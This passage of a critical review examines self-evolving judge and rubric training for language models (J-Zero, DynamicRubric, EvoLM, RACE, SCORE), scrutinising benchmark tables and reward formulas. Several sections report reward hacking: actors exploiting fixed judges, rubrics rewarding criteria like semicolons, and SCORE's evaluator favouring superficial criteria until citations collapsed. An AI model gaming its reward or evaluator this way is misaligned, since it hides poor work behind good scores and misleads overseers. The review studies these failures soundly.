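| None | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 53.07 | 15.31 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

J-Zero outscores R-Zero by 4.2 points on the checkable benchmarks and 8.0 on the open-ended ones, averaged over the two sizes. About two-thirds of the open-ended lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, which Chu and colleagues ran with an open-weight Qwen model as the judge.

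J-Zero's averages also rose in every round up to the tenth and last, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second. Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its benchmark average began to fall and reported the best checkpoint, so they used the same benchmarks to select the models and to evaluate them.

R-Zero is not the right comparison for measuring what judge training adds, because it has no judge at all. The frozen-judge version of J-Zero is, and Chu and colleagues ran it with two sizes of judge and the 4-billion-parameter solver:

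| Judge | Pairs it trained on | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (frozen) | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B | Solver over challenger | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| 8B | Subtasks over direct answer | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| 8B | Both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B | None (frozen) | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B | Both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the larger judge, retraining added 1.7 points on the checkable benchmarks, about a third of the lead over R-Zero, and 4.4 points on the open-ended ones, just over half of the lead there. With the smaller judge, it added 0.6 and 2.8 points. Retraining helped in all four comparisons, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

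The size of the gain is less certain, because replacing the large frozen judge with the small frozen one raised the open-ended average by 3.2 points, nearly as much as retraining did. Either the smaller judge suited this solver better, or results vary widely between runs.

The frozen-judge run kept pace with the full loop for three rounds and then leveled off. Chu and colleagues infer that the solver had reached the limit of the frozen judge's ability to tell answers apart. The timing fits another explanation equally well, because the subtask labels also became mostly correct in the fourth round. Measuring how often the frozen judge's scores tied or misranked answers in each round would help distinguish the two explanations.

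The gains also depend on the starting model. Both Qwen models had only completed pretraining, so they had a lot to learn about answering requests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been trained to answer them, and J-Zero improved its checkable average by 1.9 points and its open-ended average by less than half a point.

### How much human data "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in J-Zero refers to the tasks and answers, which all come from the loop. The judge, however, starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a finished reward model. The paper that introduced it is subtitled *Scaling Preference Data Curation via Human-AI Synergy*, so people helped select the preferences it was trained on. Its RM-Bench accuracy was already 92.61% before the first round, and the whole loop added 1.34 points.

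The loop thus builds on a judge that had learned from human preferences, so it doesn't show that a model can develop such a judge by itself. The comparison with R-Zero and G-Zero is also uneven, since neither uses a reward model trained on preferences. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge began as a ready-made model and suggest building all three roles from one base model as future work.

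### Retraining on current and on outdated responses

*J-Zero* compares a judge that keeps training with one that stops. The advantage of continued training could come from the extra training itself, even if the responses used are out of date. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* separates the effect of extra training from the effect of current responses by comparing training on old responses with training on new ones.

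The system, DynamicRubric, divides the judge into two models. A rubric writer takes the prompt and eight responses from the current actor, and produces a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen scorer applies each criterion to each response, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The rubric writer and the actor are separate copies of Qwen3-8B, both trained with GRPO.

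The rubric writer earns one reward for criteria that separate the current responses:

Separation reward = Σ w · v(1 − v) / Σ w

Here w is a criterion's weight and v is the share of responses that meet it. A criterion that four of the eight responses meet contributes 0.25 before weighting, one that seven meet contributes 0.11, and one that all eight meet contributes nothing. This reward needs no labels, but it doesn't measure quality. For example, a criterion that checks whether a response contains a semicolon might split the group evenly and earn the full 0.25.

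A further reward supplies the missing direction. The scorer applies the same rubric to seven older, already ranked responses from a public dataset called Nectar, and the rubric writer gets a higher reward if the scores reproduce that ranking. The measure of a good rubric therefore comes from outside the loop, although the rubric writer never sees the ranked responses.

To test the effect of current data, the researchers trained a rubric writer on responses from the original actor and then used it to train the actor once. From there, they ran two comparisons:

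- They trained the rubric writer further, either on the original actor's responses or on the improved actor's. The improved actor's responses produced larger gains in judging, while further training on the old ones sometimes made judging worse.
- They trained the improved actor further, using either the old rubric writer or the one updated on current responses. The updated one improved the actor on all four open-ended benchmarks, and the old one brought smaller gains.

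The paper's text gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The comparison of rubric writers is more informative because both received further training and only the age of the responses differed. In the comparison of actors, the updated rubric writer had also trained for longer. Comparing it with the rubric writer given extra training on old responses would have controlled for this.

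With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the actor's win rate rose from 38.5% to 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 9.0% to 21.0% on the newer version of Arena-Hard. Another copy of the actor, trained with rubrics that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompts alone, reached 58.5% and 15.7%. Training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 35.2%, although that model had scored higher on JudgeBench than the trained rubric writer (66.0% versus 57.4%).

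The rubric writer's average accuracy on six judging benchmarks also rose, from 37.8% to 58.1%. It reached 56.9% when trained with only the separation reward, which contains no information about quality. These benchmarks count a tie as a wrong answer, so learning to break ties would raise the score even if the rubric writer got no better at judging quality. Before training, it scored 36.4% on JudgeBench, where random guessing would score 50%, so many of its errors must have been ties.

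One printed example shows both the benefit and the risk. The task is to find the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence, and one of the two responses goes wrong by assuming that the storm rotates implausibly fast. The untrained rubric checks for shown steps and the correct formula, and both responses score 15. The trained rubric checks whether a response states its values for mass and radius, mentions wind speed or pressure, and treats the storm as a disk. With it, the better response scores 53 and the other 24. But none of the eight criteria in the example directly tests whether the rotation speed is plausible, so an actor could learn to mention all of these details and still get the physics wrong.

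WeChat now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for all AI answers in its search engine, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a test on live users, the model produced statistically significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behavior, but the company keeps the amounts confidential. User behavior is valuable evidence because no language model judged it. However, the test compared the model with WeChat's previous one, so it does not show what retraining the rubric writer contributed.

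### EvoLM and the assumption that newer is better

DynamicRubric still needs ranked responses from outside. Two months earlier, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) had tried to do without them in *EVOLM*. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes both the responses and the rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model scores the responses. Training alternates between 50 steps for responses and 50 for rubrics.

A rubric is good, in this method, if it leads the small scorer to rank a pair of responses correctly. Its reward is

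R = 0.7 · (score of chosen response − score of rejected response) + 0.3 · F

where F is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric that produces scores of 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.65. One that produces 0.9 for both earns 0.30, and one that reverses the first pair of scores earns −0.05. The format term matters in practice, since without it the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

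Li and colleagues order the pairs in three ways:

- By age. The current model's response is better than one that it wrote 20 to 100 training steps earlier.
- By question. The model guesses which question a response answers, then answers its guess. The original response is better, as in the pairs from altered instructions.
- By access to a rubric. A response that the model wrote with a rubric in view is better than one that it wrote without.

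The paper describes the method as mixing all three by default, but its table of variants lists ordering by age alone as the main setup. The mixture did worse, averaging 67.8 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 69.3 for age alone.

Ordering responses by age assumes that the actor is improving. If the actor has learned a trick that fools the scorer, its newest responses contain more of that trick, and the loop still labels them as better. The rubric writer is then rewarded for criteria that favor the trick, so the labels would make the judge worse when the actor most needs a better one. *J-Zero* tested its labels with an outside model, but the main experiments in *EVOLM* include no such check.

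The table compares actors trained for 500 steps with different sources of reward. The RewardBench 2 column shows how well each source judges, and the other columns describe the actor.

| Source of reward | RewardBench 2 | Average of 12 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, frozen | 86.4 | 59.7 | 47.9 | 28.3 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 45.9 |
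| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| Rubric writer trained by question, then frozen | 47.2 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 41.1 |
| Rubric writer trained by rubric access, then frozen | 46.0 | 68.3 | 80.2 | 35.1 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 86.2 | 42.2 |

According to the abstract, EvoLM outperforms GPT-4.1's rubrics by 25.7% on RewardBench 2 and by 3.9% in the actor's average benchmark score. These are relative gains, equal to 9.4 and 2.6 points. The 2.6 points come almost entirely from HumanEval+, and EvoLM's lead over the other 11 benchmarks is 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test among them, the untrained rubrics produced better actors than EvoLM did.

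Continued retraining adds even less. The frozen rubric writers in the table learned from pairs ordered by question or by rubric access. Alternating training raised the actor's average from 68.0 to 68.6 with pairs ordered by question, and from 68.3 to 68.6 with pairs ordered by rubric access. Ordering the pairs by age brought it to 69.3. But Li and colleagues also varied the length of the phases and the age gap, and the main setup had the highest average in each comparison. If they chose that setup because it scored highest, some of its lead is luck.

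The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B before training, so it is also unclear how much any of these rewards improved the actor. With untrained rubrics, the small scorer got 26.2% on RewardBench 2, about the same as guessing, and the actor still averaged 67.5.

The Skywork reward model, from the same series as J-Zero's starting judge, was by far the most accurate judge in the table, but the actor trained with it performed worst, 9.6 points behind EvoLM. Li and colleagues attribute this to the actor exploiting a fixed judge. J-Zero's solver did improve with a frozen Skywork judge, but it trained for only 15 steps per round and started from a much weaker model.

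Training did change the rubrics in a way that should help a small scorer. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the response used a correct method. The trained model put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144, so the scorer can look for a number instead of following a proof. The share of criteria with such specific values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. But the rubric writer has to solve the problem first, and because it shares its weights with the actor, both may arrive at the same wrong answer, which the rubric would then reward.

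Li and colleagues also tested the rubrics against criteria that experts had written for questions in health and scientific research. GPT-4.1 graded responses by the experts' criteria, and they counted how often rankings based on the model's rubrics agreed with those grades. Agreement rose from 53.0% to 58.4% on the health questions and from 57.2% to 59.3% on the research questions. Both results are still close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they are *EVOLM*'s only evidence linking better rubrics to human standards.

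### Retraining when the scores stop separating responses

A judge retrained on a fixed schedule may still stop telling many of the actor's responses apart. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (October 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues repeated EvoLM's training and counted how often the judge gave all eight responses to a prompt the same score. On 100 fixed prompts, this happened for 32% at step 200, 27% at steps 400 and 600, 29% at step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

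The RACE method retrains the rubric writer when its rubrics stop producing score differences that the actor can learn from. When a group of responses gets nearly equal scores, RACE first checks whether the responses themselves differ. If they are nearly the same, better criteria would not help, so RACE drops the group. If they differ, the rubric has failed, and the group goes into a pool for retraining. The loop switches to rubric training when too many groups have high and nearly equal scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

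The weakness of RACE is its labels. From each failed group, it takes the response that the old rubric scored highest as the chosen one and the lowest-scored as the rejected one. A new rubric earns its reward by separating the two further in the same direction:

R = (new score of chosen response − new score of rejected response) / max(old difference, 0.05)

with R limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the old rubric gave the two responses 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives them 0.90 and 0.80 earns the maximum of 1, whether or not the 0.82 was deserved. If all eight responses had the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule determines which one counts as better. A new rubric can then earn the full reward by agreeing with an arbitrary choice. The method selects exactly the cases in which the old rubric had the least to say, and then treats its opinion as correct. As in meta-rewarding,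 nothing outside the model can correct the label.

Even so, the results favored RACE. The share of prompts with equal scores stayed between 22% and 25% late in training. RACE's actor averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and its rubrics scored 49.2 on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0. When Chen and colleagues kept their method of sorting groups but returned to fixed 50-step phases, the two scores fell to 71.3 and 44.3, so the timing of the phases appears to matter.

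The comparison with EvoLM has several weaknesses. EvoLM's scores on the eight benchmarks are identical to those Li and colleagues had published, so they probably do not come from a new run. The main table leaves out AlpacaEval and HumanEval+, the benchmark where EvoLM had its biggest advantage. On JudgeBench, RACE's rubrics scored 35.0 and EvoLM's 32.2, but *EVOLM* had reported 44.4 for its own rubrics. RACE's 3-point lead is hard to interpret when two measurements of EvoLM's rubrics differ by 12 points.

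### SCORE and the reward for consistency

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) introduces SCORE, a system that trains a model to search for information and write long research reports, for which there are no reference answers. The same weights serve as both report writer and evaluator. The other four systems reward a judge or rubric for separating good responses from bad ones, even if their labels are sometimes wrong, but SCORE rewards its evaluator on a different basis.

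For each training step, the evaluator chooses which qualities to assess, such as factual accuracy or diversity of viewpoints, and how much each should count. The writer then produces eight reports on each question with these criteria in view, and the evaluator searches for evidence and scores them. The scores train the writer through GRPO. The evaluator's own reward is the average similarity between the conclusions of the eight reports:

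C = average of sim(c_i, c_j) over all 28 pairs of reports

If C is higher than its recent average, training makes the evaluator more likely to choose those criteria again. The similarity measure, TF-IDF cosine similarity, compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight.

This reward depends only on the evaluator's choice of criteria, not on the scores it gives, so an evaluator that scored every report wrongly would receive the same reward. Zhu and colleagues accurately describe consistency as a measure of stability rather than correctness, but it is the only signal that trains the evaluator's role directly.

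Consistency can easily rise without accuracy. If all eight reports repeat the same false conclusion in the same words, C reaches its maximum. Opposite conclusions can even count as agreement. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share six words, so their similarity is 0.93 when all words are weighted equally. Two reports that reach the same correct conclusion in different words could score close to 0. Criteria that lead to short, generic conclusions would therefore score better than criteria that encourage a range of views, even for questions on which a good report should include several.

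SERL also rewarded consistency, but among its judge's own verdicts. SCORE instead requires the reports to be consistent, which gives the evaluator an incentive to make the writer predictable.

Zhu and colleagues saw an example of this when they froze the writer and trained only the evaluator. The share of valid citations fell steeply. They think the evaluator had learned to choose superficial criteria that led to uniform text and to avoid those that required careful citation, because citations varied from report to report. The full system limits such behavior with an outside controller, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Every five steps, the controller reviews the training statistics and adjusts the evaluator's rules, such as which qualities the evaluator must include and how many searches it must make.

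With all parts in place, the reports improved. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested each in two research programs. On DeepResearchBench, the overall scores were:

| Model and research program | Before training | DPO | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, open-deep-research | 27.00 | 26.13 | 30.07 |
| Qwen, open-deep-research | 31.92 | 33.91 | 34.43 |
| Llama, gpt-researcher | 28.92 | 33.58 | 33.89 |
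| Qwen, gpt-researcher | 32.00 | 35.85 | 35.91 |

SCORE gained between 2.5 and 5.0 points, but in three of the four cases it finished within about half a point of ordinary DPO. Its clearest advantage was in citations. In the last case, it raised the share of valid citations from 36% to 66%, while DPO lowered it to 31%. Readability fell in all four cases. GPT-5.2, which shaped the evaluator's rules during training, also graded the reports. The experiments did not measure whether the evaluator's judgments became more accurate.

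Training was also fragile. The rewards hardly improved with three reports per question, and the variety of the model's outputs suddenly collapsed with ten, although more reports should measure consistency more precisely. Zhu and colleagues suggest that precise rewards made both roles change faster, and that each role then pushed the other further from the starting model.

More training data also caused an earlier collapse. Rewards rose and then fell, and the reports became less accurate as the writer learned to exploit the evaluator's blind spots. The main runs lasted only 50 to 120 steps, with 255 questions for Qwen and 2,380 for Llama. Zhu and colleagues advise stopping early.
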